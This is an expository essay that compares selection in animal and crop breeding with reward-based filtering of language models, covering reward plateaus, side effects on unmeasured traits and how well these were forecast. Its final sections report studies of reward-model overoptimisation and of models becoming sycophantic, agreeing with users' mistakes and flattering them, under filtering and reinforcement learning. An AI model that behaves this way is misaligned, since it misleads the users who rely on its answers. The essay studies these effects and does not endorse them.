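Maize can show the same conflict in a single season. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* (Durand, Tenaillon and colleagues, 2015) describes plants selected for early or late flowering. The early families were still responding after 16 generations, but most of the late ones stopped after seven, despite having variation left. The latest plants were too infertile to contribute to the next generation. One late family kept responding until it flowered too late to produce viable seed. Breeders can detect this conflict by calculating the selection differential twice, once for the chosen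 parents and once with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. If the second figure is much lower, the parents that rank highest on the selected trait are leaving fewer offspring.

Changing the environment can reveal that a plateau was caused by a physical limit. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits* describes quail selected for body weight at four weeks. Their weight levelled off at around generation 25, but the limit disappeared when the breeders improved the diet. Food may also have been limiting High Runner mice, which ran up to 75% farther on a diet with more fat and sugar. This does not show that selection would have started working again.

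Finally, variation can remain in the components of a trait but cancel out in the total. If a breeder selects on the sum of two traits, each with a genetic variance of 1, the variance of the sum is 2 when the traits are uncorrelated but only 0.1 when their genetic correlation is −0.95. Selection can itself make the correlation more negative. A breeder can test for this by selecting on one component alone, which should improve while the other gets worse. In the High Runner mouse lines, genes that made a mouse run farther also tended to affect mothers in ways that made their offspring run less (a correlation of −0.68). This correlation had weakened by the time the lines stopped improving, so it probably did not cause the plateau.

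A plateau may also end without warning. Roberts reports that one line of large mice lost 16 g in five generations after reaching its apparent limit, although selection for size continued. The large line in the second paper suddenly became heavier after 20 generations on a plateau, probably because recombination had produced a rare combination of alleles.

### Diagnosing a flat reward

Each of these causes has a rough counterpart in a filtering loop.

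| Why reward is flat | Counterpart in breeding | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a pool are near-copies and score alike | Variation used up | Measure the spread of reward within pools, and see whether the starting model's best responses beat the current average |
| Responses differ in quality, but the reward model already gives them all its top score | Maize with too little oil to measure | Have people or a second reward model score the same pools |
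| The model cannot write anything better | Physical ceiling | Take the best of several hundred samples, then add hints or human-written answers and see whether reward rises again |
| Another training step undoes the gain | Natural selection | Train a copy on randomly chosen responses and see whether its reward falls back |
| The reward combines qualities that conflict | Components that cancel out | Score each quality separately and correlate the scores within pools |

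The fourth row covers any part of the process that favours lower-reward responses. For example, a later filter might remove long answers when the highest-reward ones are long. The team can use the breeders' double calculation here too, comparing the selection differential before and after the later filter. Restarting from the original checkpoint each round can also hold reward down, because every round must repeat the earlier progress.

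Developers can select in the opposite direction more easily than breeders can, because they can train a copy of the model on the lowest-scoring response in each pool and delete the copy afterwards. If the copy's reward drops sharply while the normal filter fails to raise reward, fine-tuning still works, and the pools still contain responses that score well below the rest but none that score well above. One would expect this near a ceiling, where most responses score close to the maximum and a few score badly.

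In one RAFT run, the final model still scored well below the responses selected in the first round. Unless the test prompts were much harder than the training prompts, the starting model could already write better responses than the final model usually wrote, so a lack of better responses can't explain the plateau. Either the responses sampled for each prompt must have become too similar for selection to help, or fine-tuning on the best ones must have stopped improving the model. The first explanation is likelier for RAFT++, whose entropy fell quickly.

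### Overoptimisation across rounds

Reward can also keep rising after quality has stopped improving. A reward model overrates some responses, and a filter that keeps the highest scores will favour them. Overoptimisation is the point at which further training raises the score but no longer improves what people wanted, or makes it worse. Anyone who tracks only reward will then miss a plateau in quality.

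One remedy is to collect new human judgements on the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using reinforcement learning and a benchmark with simulated human feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive iterations as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, but the improvements became smaller.

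Restarting from the base model at each iteration was robust but limited how far training could go. Runs with other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. If the same holds for filtering, a loop that fine-tunes the current model, as RAFT does, may carry an early mistake through every later round, even after the developer has corrected the reward model.

### What can still move when reward is flat

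An unmeasured trait can keep changing after reward has levelled off, sometimes faster than before. The formula for the forecast change in the trait, iρσ_Y, does not include the spread of reward. Best-of-8 keeps one response in eight whether the scores differ by ten points or by a thousandth of a point, so the filter selects just as strongly on whatever causes the small differences that remain.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and adds 0.05 points for each standard deviation of extra length. Length follows a bell curve and is unrelated to correctness. If half of all answers are correct, length has a correlation of only 0.1 with reward, and the formula predicts that best-of-8 will lengthen the kept answers by about 0.1 standard deviations. The actual increase is 0.97 standard deviations, because a typical pool contains four correct answers and the filter keeps the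 longest of them. Once every answer is correct, the filter keeps the longest of all eight. If length in the pool still follows a bell curve, the kept answers are then 1.42 standard deviations longer than average, but their reward is only 0.07 points higher, which would look like a plateau on a chart of average reward.

When scores tie, the code's tie-breaking rule determines which response is kept. Keeping the one the model wrote first amounts to a random choice. If the code keeps the shortest instead, answers can shorten by 1.42 standard deviations in a round that leaves reward unchanged. Checkers that mark answers only right or wrong often produce ties, so the tie-breaking code is worth checking when reviewing a loop that uses one.

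Even random selection allows drift. Over 20 rounds, a habit that appears in 10% of responses and has no connection with reward will typically move by about 3 percentage points through chance alone if the developer keeps 2,000 responses per round, and by about 9 points if the developer keeps 200. In the Illinois maize, drift could account for most of the differences between the high-oil and low-oil lines at six marker genes after 68 generations, according to *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction*.

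If the responses in each pool are nearly identical, selecting among them has little effect. Training can still change the model, as it did in the unfiltered runs by Africa and Mani and by Sumit and colleagues.

A model has more room to change when two rewarded qualities conflict. If reward is the sum of thoroughness and brevity, a model can become much more thorough and much less brief while its total score stays the same. Hillis and colleagues describe something similar in the High Runner mice, where different sets of alleles seem to produce the same running distance. They compared the mice's DNA, so their results do not show how much other traits changed.

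Retraining the reward model between rounds restarts selection. Responses that the old model scored equally may get different scores from the new one, and ρ can change size or sign for any trait, so the team has to estimate it again before the next round. Average rewards from before and after retraining are not comparable, so to check whether progress has stopped, the team can use the new model to score responses from the current and earlier checkpoints to the same prompts.

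## What breeding programmes did to unselected traits, and how well it was forecast

Breeders have changed farm animals and crops greatly by selecting on one or two traits, and many reports describe what happened to the others. Most of these reports compare recent animals with older ones, which had different feed, housing and veterinary care. The best evidence comes from programmes with an unselected control line. In a few experiments, researchers also calculated the expected change in an unselected trait and compared it with the actual change.

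### Milk and fertility in Holstein cows

Between 1964 and 2004, the average annual milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and the time cows needed to conceive rose by about 30 days. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, could separate the effects of genes from those of management because the University of Minnesota had kept one group of Holsteins unselected since 1964, while another group under the same management was still selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected group, while the selected group followed the national trend in both. Breeders were not selecting for poor fertility, and the United States had no genetic evaluation of fertility until 2003, so the decline was very probably a correlated response to selection for milk.

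The DNA of the two groups supports this. At about 40% of the 45,878 positions examined, allele frequencies differed between unselected and modern cows by at least ten percentage points. Ten points was roughly the largest difference the researchers saw between two groups of modern cows. Some of the changed regions contained genes known to affect fertility. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower the pregnancy rate than such variants were across the whole genome.

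Results from smaller experiments with control lines are less uniform. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) lists four that compared the fertility of cows selected for yield with that of controls. The smallest found by far the largest effect, with ten selected cows taking an average of 217 days from calving to conception and ten controls taking 74. A study of Jerseys with 1,056 observations found 110 days for selected cows and 99 for controls. Another, with 625 observations, found no significant difference in the trend, although the selected cows gave about 2,200 kg more milk. The fourth found no significant difference in the number of inseminations.

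Breeding organisations responded by adding fertility to the selection index, the weighted sum of traits on which they rank bulls and cows. Norway did this in 1972, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2003. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, tracked fertility in the Israeli herd using "conception status", which is 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to conceive. Although the heritability of fertility is only 0.05, the average breeding value for conception status rose by 2.9 points between cows born in 2000 and those born in 2018, after falling by about one point over the previous two decades. Breeding values for protein, which still had the largest weight in the index, continued to rise.

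The cows' actual fertility did not recover. Average conception status fell from 55.6 for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 for those born in 2018. Something other than genes, such as management or the demands of higher yields, must have lowered fertility by more than breeding raised it. Anyone looking only at conception records would have concluded that the new index had failed.

### Growth and health in broiler chickens

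Broilers, chickens raised for meat, show how feed and genes can combine. *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (Hill, 2008) describes a trial in which Havenstein and colleagues raised a commercial strain from 2001 and a strain unselected since 1957 on feed typical of each year. The table gives the weights of male birds at 42 days.

| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
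|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | 591 g | 641 g |
| 2001 strain | 2,271 g | 2,903 g |

Modern feed alone added 50 g to the old strain's weight, modern genes alone added 1,680 g, and the two together added 2,312 g. The remaining 582 g appeared only when birds had both, so the genetic share of the improvement depends on which feed is used for the comparison. Hill estimates this share at about 80%.

Rauw and colleagues report that in an earlier trial with a 1991 commercial strain, 9.7% of the commercial birds had died by 42 days, compared with 2.2% of the 1957 strain. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a defect in the cartilage of the leg, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the 1957 birds. Most of the commercial birds that died after three weeks of age had leg problems, died suddenly or had ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen associated with heart failure. Ascites used to occur at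 high altitude, where oxygen is scarce, but since about 1980 it has also affected broilers at sea level. Fast growth requires more oxygen, but selection for growth has made the heart and lungs smaller relative to the body.

Selection for growth also weakened some immune functions in poultry. Fast-growing broilers produced fewer antibodies than unselected birds, but their macrophages and natural killer cells, which attack infections without prior exposure, worked about equally well. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of turkeys selected for weight died, compared with 1.6% of an unselected line. Rauw cites a meta-analysis by van der Most and colleagues in which selection for faster growth in poultry had a large negative effect on overall immune function.

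The 1991 comparison may exaggerate the effect of selection on health because the two strains did not descend from the same population. The mortality gap had also narrowed by the 2001 trial, in which 3.6% of the commercial birds and 2.1% of the 1957 strain died by 42 days. The breeding company Aviagen made a better-matched comparison between three of its 2005 lines and the unselected 1972 lines from which they descended. The modern birds weighed 2,595 g at 42 days and the older lines 1,216 g. Mortality was similar, at 4.2% for the modern birds and 3.9% for the older ones, and 75% of the modern birds had good leg health, compared with 68% of the older ones.

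These are the company's own figures, but Hill cites other data showing that leg health worsened at first and improved once breeders selected for it. Growth and leg health then improved together. The early decline was therefore a real side effect of leaving leg health out of the selection criteria.

### Hens selected singly and in groups

Laying hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes fatally, so a hen's survival depends partly on her cage mates' genes. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain why choosing the best individuals can then make the flock worse. Each hen has a direct genetic effect, A_D, on her own survival and a social genetic effect, A_S, on the survival of each cage mate. In a cage of n hens, her total effect is

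A_D + (n − 1)A_S.

If cage mates are unrelated and the breeder picks the hens with the best individual records, the response is proportional to

Var(A_D) + (n − 1)Cov(A_D, A_S).

Suppose the variance of the direct effect is 1 and its covariance with the social effect is −0.2, because hens that survive well tend to be aggressive. With nine hens to a cage, each hen has eight cage mates, so the sum is 1 − 8 × 0.2, or −0.6. Because the sum is negative, survival in the flock would fall even though the breeder selected for it.

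William Muir avoided this problem by selecting whole families. He housed each rooster's daughters together in cages of nine and kept or rejected each family based on the group's performance. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens housed one to a cage. Changes in conditions could explain part of this drop, since the unselected line did not live in shared cages during those generations. Ellen and colleagues mention that survival in another experiment differed by 20% between two sites housing the same generation. In the seventh generation, when selected, control and commercial hens all lived in shared cages, the selected hens had significantly better plumage than either of the other lines, and body weight did not differ significantly.

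Muir also tested individual selection in Japanese quail, selecting one line on direct effects alone and another on the total effect, both for weight at six weeks (*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*). The line selected on the total effect gained 0.52 g per hatch, while the line selected on direct effects gained nothing and its mortality rose by 0.32 deaths per hatch. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports a later experiment in which groups of relatives gained ten times as much as random groups. The gains did not differ significantly from the theoretical forecasts. A filtering loop could have the same problem as individual selection if several copies of a model work together but the reward model scores each copy's output separately.

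### Tomatoes, a potato and tame foxes

Tomato breeders have long favoured fruit that is evenly pale green before it ripens, because growers can more easily judge when to pick it. *Uniform ripening Encodes a Golden 2-like Transcription Factor* (Powell et al., 2012) traced this trait to a defect in a gene that promotes chloroplast development in the fruit. Increasing the activity of genes of this type raised the sugar content of ripe fruit. Selection for colour therefore reduced sweetness, a clear case of pleiotropy. *A Chemical Genetic Roadmap to Improved Tomato Flavor* (Tieman et al., 2017) found that modern varieties also contain less of many other flavour chemicals than older ones, but its comparison doesn't establish which selected trait caused each loss.

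The Lenape potato, released in the United States in 1967, made excellent crisps. Its developers withdrew it in 1970, after chemists found high levels of glycoalkaloids, the potato's natural toxins. Tubers contained around 30 mg per 100 g, above the customary limit of 20 mg. The high levels probably came from a wild potato among Lenape's ancestors. They arose without many generations of selection, and one chemical test before release would have revealed them.

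In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 12.4% of the tame foxes had white patches on the head, compared with 0.7% of other farm foxes. Curled tails had also become more common, but floppy ears, the most famous side effect, occurred in only 0.23% of the tame foxes, compared with 0.17% of the others.

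*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord et al., 2020) traced the foxes' ancestry to Canadian fur farms, where some animals were already tame and some had white patches. Selection for tameness in Siberia therefore did not create these traits. It may have made them more common, but so could chance in a line with few founders, and one tame line is not enough evidence to tell the two explanations apart.

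### Traits that stayed put or improved

Rauw and colleagues drew on over 100 references, but their review looked for undesirable effects, as its title states, so it cannot show how often selection leaves other traits unchanged. It does include null results. One experiment found no significant difference between selected and control cows in udder swelling, difficult calvings or retained placentas after 23 years of selection for milk. Genetic correlations from Nordic health records suggest that cows bred for yield have a higher risk of mastitis and leg problems but a lower risk of ovarian cysts. In pigs, five generations of selection for fast or slow growth had no significant effect on the soundness of the front legs.

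Hill, who focused on production, gives more examples of traits that stayed the same or improved. A 1993 line of laying hens produced more and larger eggs than an unselected line from 1950 and began laying four weeks earlier, but weighed almost the same at 18 weeks (1,429 g and 1,440 g). Commercial turkeys from 2003 reached 11 kg in about half the time a 1966 line needed, and their mortality was no higher. Over 15 years, American pigs became leaner and grew faster, while Yorkshire litters became slightly larger.

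Some of these traits remained stable because breeders were selecting for them. Pig breeders, for instance, had begun to give litter size more weight. A trait's stability is therefore weak evidence that selection on production alone would not have changed it.

The direction of a side effect can also vary between programmes. A review by Rauw and colleagues (2017) cites studies in which selection for juvenile weight made poultry less aggressive and selection for egg production made hens more aggressive. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) compares two kinds of extreme muscularity. In cattle, inactivating the myostatin gene increases muscle but also causes difficult births and lower calf survival. Sheep with the callipyge gene look similar and have neither problem, but their meat is tougher. Breeders therefore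 can't forecast a side effect from the selected trait alone, because it also depends on the genes that produced the change.

Van Marle-Köster and Visser also describe inherited diseases that spread in dairy cattle because breeders used a few outstanding bulls too heavily. These diseases have little to do with milk yield itself, and could have spread under any breeding goal if breeders had relied on so few bulls.

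### Calculated and observed changes

Cheng, Rouvier and colleagues (2009, *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*) selected ducks for the number of fertile eggs they laid after a single insemination. They measured the response against a control line and calculated an expected response from breeding values. The table gives the difference between the selected and control lines after 11 generations.

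| Trait, per insemination | Calculated | Observed (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile eggs (the selected trait) | 4.14 | 3.83 ± 0.84 |
| Days until the last fertile egg | 4.80 | 4.06 ± 0.79 |
| Eggs put in the incubator | 1.59 | 1.35 ± 0.68 |
| Ducklings hatched | 2.50 | 1.91 ± 0.73 |
| Dead embryos | 1.26 | 1.92 ± 0.40 |

All five calculated values have the right sign and lie within two standard errors of the observed ones. But the calculation used records from every generation, including those it was supposed to predict, so it was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. The unselected traits were also easy to predict, because only a fertile egg can produce a duckling or a dead embryo. The observed differences also fluctuated a good deal, with the gap between the lines for ducklings going from 1.77 to 2.79 to 1.91 in the last three generations.

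A harder test used *Brassica rapa*, a species that includes turnips. In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) used data from three generations of selection for tall or short plants. They estimated genetic variances and covariances from an unselected line and put them into Lande's equation. Three measures of flower size and 12 scent compounds all had positive genetic correlations with height, so the team forecast larger, more strongly scented flowers in the tall line and smaller, more weakly scented ones in the short line.

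Most scents changed in the forecast direction, but flower size did not. It hardly changed in the tall line and increased in the short one. About half of the scent forecasts were too imprecise to rule out zero change, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems.

Zu and colleagues applied the same estimates to plants that bumblebees or hoverflies had pollinated for nine generations. In the bumblebee lines, the forecast was right for nine of the 12 scents but exaggerated the changes in flower size. In the hoverfly lines, flower size again changed in the opposite direction to the forecast, and the forecast was both clear and correct for only one scent. Zu and colleagues suggest that limited resources and self-pollination, which the equation leaves out, may explain some of the errors.

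Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, report a more complete failure. They bred medaka, a small fish, for six generations in three lines, choosing the longest fish in one, the shortest in another and fish of any length in the third, the control. In all three lines, they discarded fish that were still immature at about 75 days. Using data from before the lines separated and from the control line afterwards, they estimated a genetic correlation of 0.87 between body length and the probability of being mature by that age. They forecast that the large line would become longer and mature earlier, and that the small line would become shorter and mature later.

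The large line became about 6% longer than the control line, less than forecast, and made nearly all of this gain in two generations. The small line did not become shorter. Maturity changed in the direction opposite to the forecast in both lines, with the large line maturing later than the control line and the small line earlier. Chance changes, simulated on the actual family tree, could not account for the mismatch. Le Rouzic and colleagues considered 13 standard explanations for uneven responses and found none convincing.

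The sign of the maturity forecast was unusually easy to get wrong because selection acted on both length and maturity. In the large line, the selection gradient was positive for length and negative for maturity. The forecast was therefore the sum of an indirect rise through length and a smaller direct fall, and a moderate error in either could reverse its sign. The experiment also had only one line for each direction of selection, with about 15 breeding pairs.

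Forecasts for a commercial herd can be wrong in more predictable ways. Weller and colleagues compared expected and realised genetic trends for the nine traits in the Israeli index, after setting the assumed strength of selection so that the expected total economic gain equalled the realised gain. Fertility, udder health and length of productive life improved more than expected, and milk, fat and protein improved less. One likely reason is that natural selection and farmers' choices of bulls also favour fertile, long-lived cows, while the forecast accounts only for selection on the index.

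### Why genetic correlations change

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, explained why forecasts for unselected traits go out of date faster than those for the selected trait. Consider a gene with two alleles, one of which has frequency q. If each copy of that allele adds a to the first trait and b to the second, the gene contributes

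2q(1 − q)a² to the genetic variance of the first trait, and

2q(1 − q)ab to the genetic covariance between the two.

Contributions to the variance are always positive, but contributions to the covariance can have either sign and partly cancel out. Suppose some genes affect both traits in the same direction and contribute +6 to the covariance, while others affect them in opposite directions and contribute −4, giving a covariance of 2. If each gene's effects on the two traits are equal in size, these genes contribute 10 to the variance of each trait. If selection then reduces the first group's contribution by 10% and increases the second group's by 10%, the variance falls from 10 to 9.8, but the covariance falls from 2 to 1. A forecast made from the original values would be off by 2% for the selected trait, while the correlated response would be about half the forecast.

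Even without cancellation, the covariance is less stable than the variance because fewer genes usually contribute to it, so a change in any one of them matters more.

The formula also explains why selecting up and down can have unequal side effects. The factor 2q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5. If an allele that raises the selected trait starts at a frequency of 0.2, the factor is 0.32. Selecting upwards to a frequency of 0.3 increases it to 0.42, and selecting downwards to 0.1 reduces it to 0.18. If the allele also raises a second trait, the next generation's correlated response will be larger in the upward line than in the downward one. Bohren and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for a fruit fly experiment by Clayton and colleagues, in which selection for more bristles on one part of the body increased bristles on another part, but selection for fewer generally had no effect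 there.

A correlated response can reverse while selection continues in the same direction. Bohren and colleagues simulated nine generations with four genes of equal effect. One affected only the first trait, one affected only the second, one raised both, and one raised the first but lowered the second. The last gene's allele started at a frequency of 0.2 and the others at 0.5. The starting genetic correlation was therefore about +0.14, so selection on either trait should have raised the other.

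Selection on the second trait raised the first by 0.38 standard deviations per unit of selection intensity, but selection on the first left the second 0.39 lower. The allele with opposing effects on the two traits was rare at the start, so it had further to rise than the allele that improved both. Repeating the calculation shows that the genetic covariance becomes negative after two generations.

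Real traits involve many more genes, so such changes take longer. With 100 genes of each kind instead of one, the asymmetry in the early generations would be a tenth to a hundredth as large. Bohren and colleagues still thought symmetrical responses were perhaps more surprising than asymmetrical ones. They expected the most common cause of asymmetry to be genes that have opposite effects on the two traits and allele frequencies other than 0.5.

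Selection can weaken a favourable correlation or strengthen an unfavourable one. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* (Ghiasi and Ghavi Hossein-Zadeh, 2026) simulated 50 generations of selection in dairy cattle. With only variants that improved both milk and fertility, the correlation between breeding values for the two traits fell from 0.65 to 0.34. With only variants that increased milk and harmed fertility, it went from −0.60 to −0.93. The simulation took the direction of each variant's effect from real cattle but drew its size at random, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast results in a real herd.

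Forecasts also become less accurate when selection changes the variance of the selected trait itself. After three generations of selection, the genetic variance of height in Zu and colleagues' tall plants was about 2.8 cm², while the short and control lines still had about 23 cm². Estimates from the control line were therefore still reasonable for the short line but badly out of date for the tall one.

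Estimates from one population also may not apply to another. In pigs, for example, the link between leanness and weak legs can depend on the breed. In Swedish-type breeding data, Rauw and colleagues give genetic correlations between lean percentage and leg score of −0.43 for Landrace pigs and −0.09 for Yorkshires.

### How long a forecast lasts

The clearest evidence of how long a forecast stays accurate comes from an experiment by Falconer, which Bohren and colleagues describe. He selected one line of mice for growth on plentiful feed and another for growth on restricted feed, and measured how much each improved on the other diet. The genetic correlations he calculated from the two lines' responses were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13. A forecast from the starting population could have been accurate for about four generations, but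 after that it would have been wrong for both lines.

Genetic correlations can be much more stable in large herds selected on many traits than in experiments that select hard on one trait in a few dozen animals. In Israeli Holsteins, the genetic correlation between protein yield and conception status stayed between −0.37 and −0.38 across three periods covering nearly 30 years of births. Breeders there selected on many traits at once, which spread selection over many genes, so no allele's frequency had to change quickly.

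For strong selection on a single score, a reasonable working rule is to trust a forecast for one generation and treat it as provisional for up to about four, provided the genetic correlation is strong and well estimated. The flower-size forecasts failed within three generations, so four is optimistic for some traits. Bohren and colleagues recommended re-estimating the genetic parameters every generation.

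How close selection is to its limit matters more than how many generations have passed. In Bohren and colleagues' simulations, genetic covariance differed most between lines about halfway to the selection limit, almost regardless of the number of genes. A programme that gets halfway in three generations should therefore re-estimate genetic covariance far more often than one that takes thirty.

The sign of a correlated response can usually be forecast more reliably than its size. Le Rouzic and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier selection experiments that the theory predicts short-term changes in the selected trait well and correlated changes "at least qualitatively", but can be inconsistent when selection acts on several traits. The sign is least reliable when the correlation is weak, because small changes in opposing genes can reverse it, or when direct and indirect selection pull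 a trait in opposite directions, as in the medaka. A forecast of little or no change is therefore worth checking as carefully as a forecast of harm.

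## What filtering has done to language models, and whether the equations forecast it

Developers rarely publish how a filtering loop changed traits that the reward model does not measure. The clearest account is two paragraphs in Meta's paper on its Llama 2 models, and most other evidence comes from two related procedures. In filtering at inference, a developer shows the user the highest-scoring of n responses and trains nothing, so the result reflects selection alone. In reinforcement learning, the weights change after every batch, and low-scoring responses influence the change as well as high-scoring ones. Results from either procedure may not hold for filtered fine-tuning, in which the model trains only on the highest-scoring responses, because a trait can rise under one procedure and fall under another even with the same reward model.

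### Llama 2 and the rhyming problem

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, an open chat model from 2023, in five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used only filtered fine-tuning until V4 and then added reinforcement learning. For each version, Meta drew the pools of answers from the latest model and scored them with the best reward model it had at the time. It drew pools only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the kept answers, so a side effect in the large model could reach all the others.

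Up to V3, each version learned only from answers written by the version before it. V3 was better overall, but it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems. From then on, the team also included the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they published no figures for the decline in rhyming or its recovery.

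The team found the problem through qualitative analysis of the model's output, while the scores looked good. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety at around V3. As a safeguard, the team also compared their reward with that of a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence.

Touvron and colleagues suspected forgetting, in which a network loses an ability while training on something else. They also mention that each new version started again from the base model, so anything V1 had learned about rhyme could reach V3 only through the answers V2 wrote. The loss could have occurred in several ways. The reward model may have ranked rhyming poems below unrhymed ones, perhaps because the rhymes forced awkward wording. The filter may have kept so few poems that the good ones were lost by chance. Or the kept poems may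 have rhymed well but had too little weight in training to preserve the skill.

Adding older answers would help in all these cases, so we can't infer the cause from the repair. The team also retrained its reward models and collected new prompts between versions, which could have contributed. The team could have narrowed down the cause by measuring how often poems rhymed in the pools, in the kept answers and in the new model's output. A drop between the pools and the kept answers would point to selection or chance, and a drop between the kept answers and the new model's output would point to fine-tuning.

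### Longer answers

Length is the side effect with the most data because it is easy to count. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a comparison of training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, reports an average of 278 characters per answer before the reward model was used. Filtering at inference, which kept the best of 16 answers, gave an average of 570 characters. After reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, then the standard algorithm), the average was 637. The paper gives this last figure in tokens (word fragments), but it must be in characters because answers were limited to 300 tokens.

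The formula iρσ_Y can reproduce the increase under best-of-16, but only if reward and length are strongly correlated. Since i is 1.77, an increase of 292 characters requires ρσ_Y to be 165 characters. If lengths within a pool had a standard deviation of 300 characters, ρ would have to be 0.55. This is plausible, since the human and simulated judges in *AlpacaFarm* both preferred longer answers. But the best-of-16 candidates were sampled at temperature 1.0, while the 278-character baseline was sampled at 0.7. Some of the increase may therefore be due to temperature, and calculating how much would require the average length of the candidates.

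*A Long Way to Go* (2023) also found that reinforcement learning with PPO lengthened answers in every setting it examined, and that reward rose with length. It studies how much of the apparent improvement from PPO is due to longer answers alone.

Filtered fine-tuning had a much smaller effect in the RAFT runs. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the final models' answers were between 0.5% and 11% longer than the starting model's. The formula predicts that length increases with n, but it did not in these runs. At a temperature of 0.85, answers grew by 8% with 8 responses per prompt, 4% with 16 and 3% with 32, although the final reward rose with each increase in n. The runs with 8 responses lasted more rounds, which may partly explain this. The 128-token limit on generated responses may also have restricted growth.

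In the same experiments, with the same starting model and reward model, PPO made answers 12% shorter. The two methods also differed in other ways, including how many weights they trained and how they sampled, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of filtering. The comparison does show that knowing the reward model is not enough to forecast even whether answers will get longer or shorter. In the human preference data used to train that reward model, preferred answers were only about 7% longer than rejected ones, so the correlation between length and reward was probably weak, and other influences could easily outweigh it.

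### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied it with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They first filtered at inference, choosing from up to 32 responses per prompt from an earlier Claude model. Stronger selection made the model less likely to change an answer to suit the user's belief or to repeat a user's mistake.

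During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise an argument more when the user liked it. This training used the same reward model but a different starting model and different prompts. A reward correlation depends on both the reward model and the set of pools, so it can change sign when the pools change.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tested a variant of the reward model whose input began with a request for truthful responses. This variant consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original. The original therefore favoured some sycophantic answers, even though selecting with it reduced sycophancy overall. A team that tracked only whether sycophancy rose or fell would have missed this.

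Their most extreme test drew 4,096 responses per prompt from a model instructed to agree with common misconceptions. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model's top-ranked answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An idealised scorer that always prefers a truthful answer reduced this to about 25%. Presumably, none of the responses in the remaining cases were truthful.

#### A formula for any n

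Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact expression for how much filtering at inference changes any trait g. Let U be a response's reward rank, meaning the share of the model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. The best of N responses then changes the trait's average by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This is the selection term of the Price equation with the usual best-of-n weight, and a team can estimate it before selecting anything. For a yes-or-no trait present in a share p of responses, it becomes

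p(1 − p) · N · (u₁ − u₀),

where u₁ is the average of U^(N−1) among responses with the trait and u₀ the average among those without it. The change is small if the model almost always or almost never shows the trait, so a model that is confident of the facts has little room to become more sycophantic through selection.

A larger N gives more weight to the very top of the ranking, so the direction of a side effect can depend on N. Suppose 10% of responses agree with a user's mistake. A fifth of these are so persuasive that they fill the top 2% of the ranking, and the rest rank at the 35th percentile on average. With best-of-2, the share of winners that agree falls slightly, to 9.6%. With best-of-64, it rises to at least 73%, because that is how often a pool of 64 contains one of the persuasive responses. A pilot with a small N could therefore show a slight decline in agreement even though a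 larger N would increase it.

#### Testing the direction of change

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether reward scores can predict the direction of change. They generated 128 responses to each of a set of factual questions where the user had added a wrong answer or an objection such as "Are you sure?". The instruction was to endorse the user's error for half of the responses and to correct it for the other half. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave a higher average score to the responses that endorsed the error.

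They next applied best-of-N to the ordinary responses of a standard instruction-tuned model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others. The scores, which came from a different model's responses, had correctly forecast the direction of these changes, but only the direction and only for filtering at inference. A version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the original over the full set of questions.

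The bias in the reward can come from the people who compared responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under the standard formula for training a reward model, agreement scores higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. The reward can therefore favour correction even when people are more likely to prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if people favour the agreeing answer with 60% probability in three quarters of pairs, and the correcting answer with 95% probability in the rest, the average log-odds are −0.43 and the reward favours correction.

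#### Sycophancy from earlier training

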